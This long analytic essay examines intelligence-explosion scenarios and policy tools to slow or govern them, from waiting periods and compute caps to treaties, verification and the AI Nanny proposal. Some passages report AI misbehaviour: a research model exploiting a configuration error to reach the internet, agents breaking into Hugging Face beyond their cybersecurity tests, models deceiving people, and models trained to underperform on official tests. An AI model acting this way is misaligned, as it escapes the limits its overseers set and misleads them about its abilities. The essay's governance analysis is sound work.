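| Compute for running AI | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| AI research effort | 5 times | 25 times |
| AI research effort after ten years | 10 million times | 100 trillion times |

Even the conservative case involves far more than 620 times the effort, and in the model it produces over 300 years of progress in a decade.

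Such a large margin suggests that the result depends less on the exact growth rates than on whether thinking can replace everything else in research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a version in which laboratory work and equipment have a weight of 30% and do not grow, which raises the required increase in thinking to roughly 7,000-fold. The conservative case still easily exceeds this. But this version assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. If the elasticity of substitution between them were 0.5, even unlimited thinking would raise research output only 3.3-fold and technological growth about 2.5-fold. A decade would then bring about 25 years of progress unless laboratories also expanded.

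MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge a related problem, which they credit to Trammell. If progress depended on the logarithm of research effort, a ten-million-fold increase in effort would make progress only about 13 times faster, even before ideas became harder to find. They say the case is no longer clear under that assumption.

They reply that AI could design much better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They add that rapid progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for slow progress elsewhere. Letting some fields make up for others makes the claim easier to satisfy but changes its meaning. A decade with several centuries of progress in mathematics and only ten years of progress in medicine would look very different from the twentieth century compressed into ten years. New inventions could also take decades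 to spread, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect in *AI as Normal Technology*.

An acceleration can be broad only if ideas spread quickly and many companies and countries have enough chips to use them. It would be evidence against a broad acceleration if the leader's advantage grew year after year, or if AI transformed AI research but discoveries in chemistry, materials and medicine came no faster.

### Growth at the pace of factories

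The speed of progress would depend on chips and factories if AI could do research well but software alone could not keep progress accelerating, either because r was below 1 or because experiments needed more chips. New chip plants have recently taken two to five years to build, so a feedback loop that required new plants would complete only two to five cycles in a decade. If each cycle increased the supply of chips tenfold, the total increase over the decade would be a hundredfold with five-year building times and a hundred-thousandfold with two-year building times.

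Robots could shorten them, and robots should get cheaper as factories make more of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to solar panels, whose price fell more than 200-fold after 1976 while installed capacity grew more than 100,000-fold, a price cut of about 27% for each doubling of capacity. If robot prices fell at the same rate, a $100,000 robot would cost about $4,000 after ten doublings. MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect a fairly gradual start, since people would have to help build the first capable robots.

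Outsiders could follow this scenario more easily than any other, because new plants, power lines and orders for machinery are hard to hide. They would probably have years of warning before an industrial explosion. If AI made several years' worth of progress while the world's stock of chips barely grew, factory output would evidently not be what limits progress. If AI took over chip design and factory planning and chip production still grew no faster, the hardware loop would be weaker than assumed here.

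### Large gains, then a plateau

A feedback loop can have little effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959, which saved researchers, including those designing the next photocopier, trips to the library. The gain was too small to sustain the loop. AI could create a much stronger loop and still run out of improvements.

*AI 2027* gives an example of how quickly this could happen. Suppose the cost of training a model like GPT-4 has been halving every year, and human researchers would run out of ways to reduce it after another five to ten years. AI that works 100 times faster would reach the same limit in 18 to 37 days. The cost would fall by a factor of 32 to about 1,000 and then level off. Anyone who measured only the first two weeks might expect the trend to continue indefinitely.

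A plateau is likely if today's methods soon reach their limits, if companies can't judge systems that outperform their human experts, or if useful data runs out. It would still change a great deal, because existing abilities would keep getting cheaper as chips improved, and companies would spend years finding uses for them. It would also tend to spread power more evenly than continued rapid progress would, because followers would catch up with the leader.

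A plateau is hard to recognise at first, because progress may resume with a new method or the next generation of chips. The evidence for a plateau would become convincing if several rounds of larger training runs and better chips added little. If software kept improving by further factors of ten, with no slowdown and no new chips, that would be strong evidence against a plateau.

### Why superintelligence would not be omnipotent

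Growth would eventually reach a limit in every scenario, because a superintelligent system would still exist in the physical world. Genewein and colleagues list limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. Physics limits signal speed, energy use and how much information a given space can hold. Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter may be impossible to make. Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately have to run in real time.

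Missing information is another limit. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days. A more intelligent forecaster might choose better measurements or build a better model, but could not recover information that nobody had collected. Economies may be even harder to predict, because people react to the forecasts.

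Some limits are mathematical. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Other problems, including some in chip design, may take impossibly long to solve exactly.

These limits rule out a machine that knows everything and can do anything, but a system could fall far short of that and still be much better than any government or company at planning, persuasion and invention. Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody can use the limits to work out whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate.

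## Ways to slow or limit an intelligence explosion

Chan and colleagues, a group of more than 20 researchers, urged governments in September 2026 to prepare for an intelligence explosion, although nobody yet knew whether one would happen. The group includes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, they wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper doesn't bind their employers.

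Chan and colleagues name three dangers:

- AI could create threats faster than people can build defences. A virus copies itself, for example, but somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.
- People could lose control of AI as they take less part in building it. A system with aims its developers never intended could corrupt the training of its successors.
- A state or company that got far ahead could escape the checks that rivals, courts and legislatures place on it.

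They recommend that governments find out how much AI research AI already does, develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and prepare society to adapt. Chan and colleagues' summary lists constraints including a speed limit on capabilities, the option to shut down dangerous experiments, and international agreements. Governments would have to prepare these in advance, because progress during an explosion would outpace normal policymaking.

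### Reports and embedded auditors

Chan and colleagues want companies to tell governments and outside auditors how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending between people and chips. The reports would also cover where AI takes part in important research decisions, who oversees it, and what has gone wrong. Existing reporting rules either don't properly cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a regulator that examined only released products could miss the start of an intelligence explosion.

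Auditors could also work inside the companies, as inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission do at power plants. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), committed his company to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which he considers the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

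An auditor who can only observe cannot stop anything, and a company that grants access voluntarily can limit what the auditor publishes, as Anthropic did with METR. Outside reviews are also slow. If AI progress were running at ten times its old pace, about two years of progress at the old pace would happen during an eleven-week review like METR's. Permanent auditors would avoid most of this delay, but they would still need a rule for when to raise the alarm. Chan and colleagues admit that an intelligence explosion is hard to define precisely and leave the definition to future work.

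### Company thresholds

A threshold specifies in advance which measurement should lead to action. Anthropic's safety policy sets one for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amended S-1 filing that it had met this threshold. It based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what its current models had done.

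Counting expected progress gives earlier warning than counting only progress that has already happened. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 included a test for the most serious level of self-improvement that was met only if a generation of progress took a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months. Three months at that pace would bring 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before the test was met. OpenAI therefore added an alternative test based on what a model could do, which might give an earlier signal.

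Any threshold a company sets for itself is weak because the company also decides when it has reached it and can change what happens next. Commercial pressure gives a company reasons to interpret doubtful evidence in its own favour. Investors may notice a public statement like Anthropic's, but they can't order a halt.

Later in November, Amodei said Anthropic had voluntarily delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (how well the model's aims match its developers' intentions). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

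Delaying the training run seems to slow AI by much less than the length of the delay, because research continues in the meantime and the run can start with better methods. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect.

### A waiting period for new models

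In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the proposed speed limit is a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland modelled both:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
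|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. They generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model, and those for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027.

A waiting period lengthens each round of the improvement loop. If a company could train a new model in two weeks and needed it to build the next one, a two-week wait would double the length of each round. Ord's theorem implies that a minimum delay in every round would also rule out singular growth, though not extremely fast growth.

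The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even on his optimistic assumption that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous capability, the waits would add only 12 weeks. Anthropic calls its version a small first step, and its main value may be to show whether a company can enforce such a rule on its own researchers.

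### What should a speed limit measure?

A law could instead limit capabilities directly. Sam Altman called for such limits in a podcast released on 6 December 2026. According to Sanders, Altman wasn't highly confident that full RSI would go well for people, and wanted "limits about how fast and how far that is allowed to go". He didn't think the limits had to last forever, because he expected people to become smarter too.

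A week earlier, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman had argued that AI companies should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies should also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold, they wrote, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

OpenAI suggests *perplexity* as the measure. It shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the words that actually come next, then:

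perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower score is better. Perplexity takes little computation to calculate and changes smoothly as models improve, which would help a regulator notice if progress accelerates.

But perplexity can miss the abilities that matter. For example, the change of setup that gave GPT-6 Astra a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not have affected its perplexity, because the model itself stayed the same. Perplexity also lacks a natural human reference point. Shlegeris and colleagues showed in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even small models beat people at predicting the next token.

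Other measures also have problems. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis. If the law limited companies to twice the old pace, Anthropic could have been well within the limit or far above it. A company could also train a model to do badly on the official test while keeping its other abilities.

OpenAI's proposal leaves out details that a working rule would need. It doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits, which is a fair description of the proposal so far. But OpenAI also says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor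 what models do, which could become a real constraint if an outside body made that judgment.

### Limiting research compute

One way to slow an intelligence explosion is to limit the compute used for AI research, since compute is easier to measure than AI abilities. California's SB 27, introduced on 8 December 2026, would cap the percentage of a company's compute that goes to frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI researchers. It would also impose a waiting period on new models. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) explains that both rules would start on 1 April 2027, though the bill doesn't yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait.

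The equation for the software loop suggests why limiting research compute and requiring a waiting period work better together. With a crowding exponent of 0.6, halving research compute would immediately slow software progress by about a third, but wouldn't change whether progress accelerates. Slowing progress tenfold would require cutting compute 46-fold. A waiting period has less effect at first and more later, when new models would otherwise go into use within days or weeks.

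Lifland and colleagues support the bill but see several ways around it. The bill exempts models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations. Better algorithms keep making models of that size more capable, so a new one might already outperform the older, larger models that the waiting period would allow. A start-up could do research with a leading company's newest model, and that company might then get the results. Companies could also choose how to measure their own compute, and independent checks of their reports wouldn't begin until October 2028.

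### Where American law stands

As of early December 2026, no US federal law limits the speed of AI progress. The main federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed on 29 September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

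Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals in Congress. The table adds the accord and SB 27.

| Measure | Status | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | In effect, voluntary | Internal safety teams, outside auditors, standards for internal controls |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards, possible limits on growth in capabilities or on inputs |
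| MONITOR Act | Federal bill | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised federal bill | Evaluations and power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| California SB 27 | State bill | Cap on research compute, waiting period for new models |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three federal proposals that directly addresses recursive self-improvement (RSI). It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, require companies to stay within limits on growth and maintain a specified level of human oversight. CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The act is also the only one of the three proposals with a Republican backer, though one such backer doesn't make it likely to pass.

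The draft's biggest problem is timing. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. Chan and colleagues cite some tentative extrapolations in which AI is automating months-long research projects by about then.

None of the federal proposals would override stronger state laws. Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but adds that liability alone can't ensure safety.

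Strict rules could also entrench the leading companies, which can pay for lawyers and auditors and withstand delays more easily than newcomers can. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios expected Amodei's June proposals to renew accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. Four months later, critics accused the company of wanting rules that were too weak. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that a leaked Anthropic draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

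A company could benefit from either kind of rule, so its support is poor evidence that a proposal is good or bad. Exempting small companies reduces the burden on newcomers but makes it easier to move research to a small partner. SB 27, for example, covers only developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. Chan and colleagues warn of another abuse, in which a government slows every company except the one it favours.

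### When one company stops

A company can halt its own work within days, without waiting for a law. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

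OpenAI used the pause to tighten security and block internet access during frontier training. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, it then resumed internal use of its most advanced models and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The pause shows that a leading company can stop some of its most valuable work to fix a specific fault. It provides little evidence about whether a company could stop for months or years, or for a problem that nobody knows how to fix.

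When one company pauses alone, its rivals gain. OpenAI said its own pause came "at a real competitive cost". If progress were ten times faster than before, competitors would advance as far in 11 days as they used to in almost four months. A cautious leader could therefore lose its lead to a less cautious company, which is why OpenAI wants shared rules. But Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

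Chips can also pile up during a pause, so research resumes at a faster pace. Suppose the number of chips triples every year, software progress rises with compute to the power 0.6, and r, the returns to software research, is 1. A milestone that is two years away at today's pace would take about 15 months without a pause, because of the extra chips. If all software research stopped for a year but chip production continued, the milestone would take about 21 months, a delay of only about six months. If the number of chips also stayed fixed during the pause, the delay would be a full year.

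Even a delay of six months could be valuable if people used the time well. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Models can now act as agents and deceive people, so researchers have more to study. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

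### An international agreement

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international deal. If China refused to cooperate, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He favours controls on chip exports, and cooperation with China where possible.

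Much of their disagreement is about how long it would take to learn to build superintelligence safely, and nobody has good evidence on this. If a year or two of extra research would be enough, America might manage without a treaty. If it would take ten years, an American slowdown without a treaty would only change who builds superintelligence first.

The most detailed treaty proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), it proposes a coalition led by the United States and China:

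- No one could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors would monitor runs above 10²².
- Owners would have to put clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in monitored facilities.
- Research that advanced towards superintelligence, or made the agreement harder to verify, would be illegal.
- People could continue to use existing AI that was considered safe.

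The figure of 16 chips is low because a small cluster can do a lot of work if it runs long enough. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A secret cluster of 10,000 chips would take about three days. That cluster would need roughly 15 megawatts, including cooling, or 0.05% of the power that all AI data centres could draw at the start of 2026.

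TSMC makes nearly all advanced chips, so inspectors could record each new one at the factory and follow it to a data centre. Chips sold before the agreement would be harder to find.

Knowing where the chips are doesn't show what they are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes to protect whistleblowers. Some of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against serious attempts to defeat it.

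Inspectors can check a training run by repeating small parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model during training and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, so nobody can alter the record later. Inspectors then choose steps at random, rerun them and compare the results. If 1% of the recorded steps were false, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The method can't detect a run on chips that the inspectors don't know about.

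A limit on large training runs would miss much of an intelligence explosion. AI systems that do research are already-trained models, so running them can look much like serving customers. They could find algorithms that let a training run of 10²⁴ operations produce a much more capable model than it does now. MIRI therefore wants to ban some research as well as large training runs, but research is much harder to inspect than chips.

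Delaying advanced AI could also delay cures that would save lives. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay could lead to 30 million deaths. Even counting only people alive now, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. So the decision depends heavily on whether the extra time would make AI safer. People would still get some of AI's benefits by using existing models during the delay.

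International cooperation remains limited. Amodei mentions a new hotline through which the United States and China can report AI incidents. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) suggests that Britain use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to promote global rules, but says it would need American and Chinese support.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries that couldn't agree on a treaty might threaten one another's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*. A country might decide not to try to dominate the world through AI because it would expect rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals' intelligence agencies would look for signs of such a project, and their governments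 could respond with covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and finally physical attacks on data centres.

The scheme doesn't require trust, and data centres are large and vulnerable. But a rival has to notice the attempt in time, and a software intelligence explosion could begin on existing chips, without any new construction visible to satellites. The leader could also have backup sites, and copies of a model stored elsewhere would survive the destruction of a building.

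False alarms could be worse under this scheme than under nuclear deterrence, because countries would be threatening to attack a research project whose progress they can only estimate, rather than to retaliate for a visible attack. A government might strike because it misread an ordinary training run, or because it expected to be too weak to strike later. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries clarify in advance whether and how they would deter others from scaling up automated research, share information about incidents, and run war games. These steps could reduce mistakes, but even a clear threat is dangerous if governments disagree about what counts as triggering it.

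### How much notice each tool needs

The table shows how much AI progress could happen before each tool started to work, measured by how long that progress would have taken at the old pace. The last row uses the 20 months from when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 to when it entered into force, and leaves out the years of negotiation beforehand.

| Tool | Calendar time needed | Progress at twice the old pace | Progress at ten times the old pace |
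|---|---|---|---|
| One company's halt | 1 week | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Outside review like METR's | 11 weeks | 5 months | 2 years |
| SB 27's limits, from the bill's introduction | 16 weeks | 7 months | 3 years |
| Most of the SAFE AI Act, after passage | 18 months | 3 years | 15 years |
| A treaty, after signing begins | 20 months | 3.3 years | 17 years |

METR estimates that Anthropic is already progressing at about twice the old pace. Chan and colleagues calculate that, without bottlenecks, progress would reach ten times its starting pace about 17 months after AI research is fully automated. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on the day of full automation, most of the act would take effect about a month too late to affect that acceleration. If progress depended on building new chip plants, lawmakers would have years to act.

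Governments could shorten these times by preparing before they knew which case they were in. Congress could pass a speed limit that took effect only when a specified measure crossed a threshold, and countries could build and test verification devices before agreeing on a treaty. Waiting for firm evidence could use up most of the time left to act, so the trigger might still have to depend on expected progress, as Anthropic's does, even though some halts would then prove unnecessary.

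## Ways to prepare society and share control

Attempts to slow AI may fail or start too late. Other measures could help people cope with an intelligence explosion, however fast it happened, by changing who controls advanced AI, who receives the income from it and how well governments handle a crisis. Goertzel and Loosemore have argued that an explosion is probable, and Goertzel has made two nearly opposite proposals about control. One is for a single AI to watch over the whole world, and the other is for nobody to own or control the most advanced AI.

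### The AI Nanny

Goertzel introduced the first idea in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) and developed it in a 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*. The paper starts from Chalmers's suggestion that if no singularity happens in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that people or human-level AIs gave up trying to create one. Goertzel describes one way this could happen, in which people build a mildly superhuman AI to prevent a singularity, either forever or until they know how to create one safely.

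"Mildly" covers a lot here. In 2011, Goertzel imagined a system about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control an enormous number of robots. Its built-in goals would include:

- leaving those goals alone and not rapidly increasing its own intelligence
- preventing technologies that threatened its work
- helping to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods
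- avoiding anything a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand
- listening to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its goals
- handing control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years

He gave five premises. The first three were that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and that people are becoming less able to monitor it. The fourth was that a nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably produced a good singularity. The fifth was that a permanent or very long restraint on technology would be undesirable.

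The most doubtful claim is that a nanny would be easier to build. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon think a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. They may overstate the difficulty. The nanny would not keep redesigning itself, so its builders would not have to prove that its goals would survive hundreds of redesigns. But they would still have to describe what people want precisely enough for a machine that controlled the world's surveillance and robots. Goertzel called this a tough problem with no perfect solution. He also raised the possibility that somebody would notice a fatal flaw just after the nanny took over, but he offered no remedy.

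Installing the AI nanny would take either close cooperation between the most powerful governments or one group acting without permission. In 2011 Goertzel thought the world was moving towards greater unity, though unevenly.

### Fast, open and decentralised AI

By 2026 Goertzel had lost that confidence. He told Shapira that geopolitics was not heading towards a benevolent, democratic world government that could manage AGI. He saw only two realistic options. Many groups around the world could each have human-level AGI, or Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin could each control a large one. Shapira asked him to imagine a dial that halved the time to every research breakthrough. Goertzel said he would turn it up, because it would speed up his own group as well as the big companies.

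Goertzel calls himself "more d/acc than e/acc". Supporters of e/acc (effective accelerationism) want faster technological progress in general, while supporters of d/acc want to speed up decentralised, democratic or defensive technology. His interest in openness dates back at least to the year of the nanny paper, when Goertzel and Pitt (2012) discussed how to make open-source AGI safer in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he calls open, decentralised AI that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning the safest route.

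Decentralisation would protect people mainly by ensuring that no single owner could use AGI to dominate others. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), Goertzel rejects the idea that AGI must get into the right hands. He thinks grandiosity and self-protection can take hold of any person, company or country under pressure, and says this has happened to him more than once. He expects that after superintelligence arrives, AIs will form what he calls a *mindplex*, something between a society and a single mind, whose members could exchange parts of their thinking directly. He told Shapira that agents who cooperate can solve more hard problems than agents who hide things from one another.

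Goertzel accepts that a mindplex could also be malevolent, so the plan depends on AIs that care about people. He compares developing such AIs to raising children. Developers would build in a capacity for compassion, then bring it out by working with the AI on beneficial projects. He says he has a mathematical argument that a compassionate, well-designed AGI would probably stay compassionate as it improved itself, but only once it was well above human level. He has no such argument for a system barely at human level, even though he expects the period between the first AGI and superintelligence to be the most dangerous. He also hasn't convinced himself that a nasty AGI would become kind.

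Misuse is a serious objection to wide access. Goertzel argued for an AI nanny partly because technology lets smaller groups do more damage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each independent operator of an advanced system has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe, by accident or on purpose. The total yearly risk is then 0.1% with 10 operators and 9.5% with 1,000. Wide access would also help defenders, but they would have to cut the risk per operator about a hundredfold to cancel that increase.

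Goertzel's group wants AGI to run on a worldwide network of machines with no central controller. Such a network would be hard for a dictator to seize, but also hard for a regulator to switch off if the AGI failed.

Shapira worried mainly about competition, in which one AI achieving its goal may prevent another from achieving its own. Goertzel called this a childish way to look at the universe and argued that cooperation is efficient, but that doesn't resolve Shapira's worry. Suppose two AIs gain 3 points each by sharing their discoveries. If one shares and the other hides its work, the one that hides gains 5 and the other gains nothing. Sharing produces the larger total, yet each AI does better by hiding. To keep cooperating, they would need shared goals or a way to detect and punish cheating.

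Goertzel also has money at stake. He leads SingularityNET, which builds decentralised AI infrastructure and belongs to an alliance with its own cryptocurrency token. The tokens were worth $541 million in total at the time of Shapira's interview. Goertzel described a future service for which customers might pay $500 a month, which would be converted into tokens behind the scenes. He is launching OpenBGI, which will have for-profit and non-profit arms. He favoured decentralised AI when the web was new, long before he had a token to sell. The money therefore probably isn't the source of his view, but it does give him a reason to underrate the objections.

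### Which problems can wait?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that aligning superintelligence would not be enough to solve humanity's other problems, because some arise before superintelligent help is available and the chance to deal with others disappears early. They therefore reject the view, held by some people who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on alignment. What people do before superintelligent help is available can also change when they get it and how they use it.

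One test of whether a decision can wait is whether people would later have the same choices and better advice. Detailed safety rules for advanced nanotechnology could probably wait, because the most dangerous kinds don't exist yet and a trustworthy AI would understand them much better than today's lawmakers do. Deciding who controls the first superintelligence can't wait, because if a small group seized it, everyone else might get only the advice that group allowed and have no power to act on it.

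MacAskill and Moorhouse divide preparation into improving decision-making in general and working on particular challenges. General preparation matters because nobody can list every problem in advance. If a century of progress happened in a decade, a ministry that took two years to respond would be about 20 years' worth of progress behind. RAND's *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power* lists practical steps, including building AI expertise in government, teaching AI skills across society, using AI and targeted laws to improve public information, and cutting bureaucracy.

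The challenges to prepare for include new weapons, the rights of digital beings and claims to resources in space. Preparing for a biological attack requires physical work, such as stockpiling protective equipment, that takes time no matter how good the AI is. Rules for sharing resources in space may be easier to agree on while nobody knows who will reach them first. It is less clear how much law to write now about digital beings, since nobody knows which systems, if any, have experiences that matter. Early laws could be badly wrong, so legislators could give them an expiry date.

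### When a few people control the AI

Anyone who tries to seize power needs soldiers, officials and other workers, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse to help. AI that did those jobs would remove this check. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore treat takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI. Solving alignment could even increase the danger of a human takeover, because a perfectly obedient AI would also obey a dictator.

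Developers could train AI to follow the law and refuse illegal orders, especially in armies and governments. That would help against a sudden coup, but not against a ruler who changed the law first, and in a disputed election two people might both claim legal authority. AI systems also don't yet follow the law reliably. In 2026, OpenAI agents that had been told only to complete cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face.

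A developer could also make the AI secretly loyal to one person. Goertzel considered this risk for the AI nanny and argued that developers would be discouraged from creating a secret password because rivals might capture and torture them to get it. That fear is a poor safeguard. His other suggestion, an open, international development process, is more promising if outsiders can detect what a developer has hidden.

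Several independent overseers could share this work. For example, a company, a government agency and an outside auditor might all have to approve any change to a powerful system's instructions. If each had a 10% chance of approving an illegal change, and their errors were unrelated, all three would approve it only 0.1% of the time. If one person had appointed all three, their errors would be related and the protection could disappear. Adding overseers would also block more good changes. If each wrongly rejected 10% of them, the three together would block 27%.

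Wide access to AI could limit the power of both developers and overseers. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calls balance of power the foundation of safety, though his company would benefit from selling AI to everyone. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam (2026) argues that plural societies have done the most for freedom and well-being, so anyone who favours a single controlling AI has the burden of proof. He accepts that many AIs would bring accidents and malicious use, but in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) he calls concentration of power the greatest risk. His historical argument is good evidence against putting one AI in charge, but it doesn't settle how widely to share the most dangerous abilities, since plural societies have never let everyone own nuclear weapons.

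Access to a superintelligence also doesn't give people control over it. Billions of people could use one on Meta's servers, and Meta could still change it or cut them off. If people could download the model, Meta would lose that power, but only those with enough chips could run it.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* combines openness with a slower pace. In its preferred scenario, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. This would give people more time to find and fix failures than Goertzel's plan would, but it relies on the kind of international cooperation that he no longer expects.

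### Income when labour loses value

Even if nobody seized power, most people could lose their income and bargaining power. *Forging a New AGI Social Contract* describes the current arrangement as one in which citizens work and pay taxes in return for protection and economic security. If AI did most of the work, citizens would have much less to offer, and governments would need very different taxes.

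Suppose half of a country's income goes to workers, who pay 30% in tax, and half to owners of capital, who pay 15%. The government collects 22.5% of national income. If workers' share fell to a fifth, it would collect only 18%, just when more people needed help. Raising the tax on capital to about 21% would make up the difference. If AI also doubled national income, the old rates would bring in 60% more than before. So the harder problem would probably be taxing owners who could move their businesses abroad or use their wealth to block the tax. A country that bought all its AI from foreign companies would also have less to tax.

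A government could also give people a share of the country's capital. Suppose national income is $90,000 per person and half of it goes to capital. A public fund that owned a fifth of all capital would earn $9,000 per person each year. If capital's share of income rose to 80%, the fund would earn $14,400 per person, before paying to replace worn-out equipment. The fund's income would therefore rise as wages' share fell, without a new law. But the government would have to buy the assets before investors bid up their prices, and whoever managed the fund would have great power over the economy. Giving shares to individuals would avoid concentrating that power, though people who needed money might sell them.

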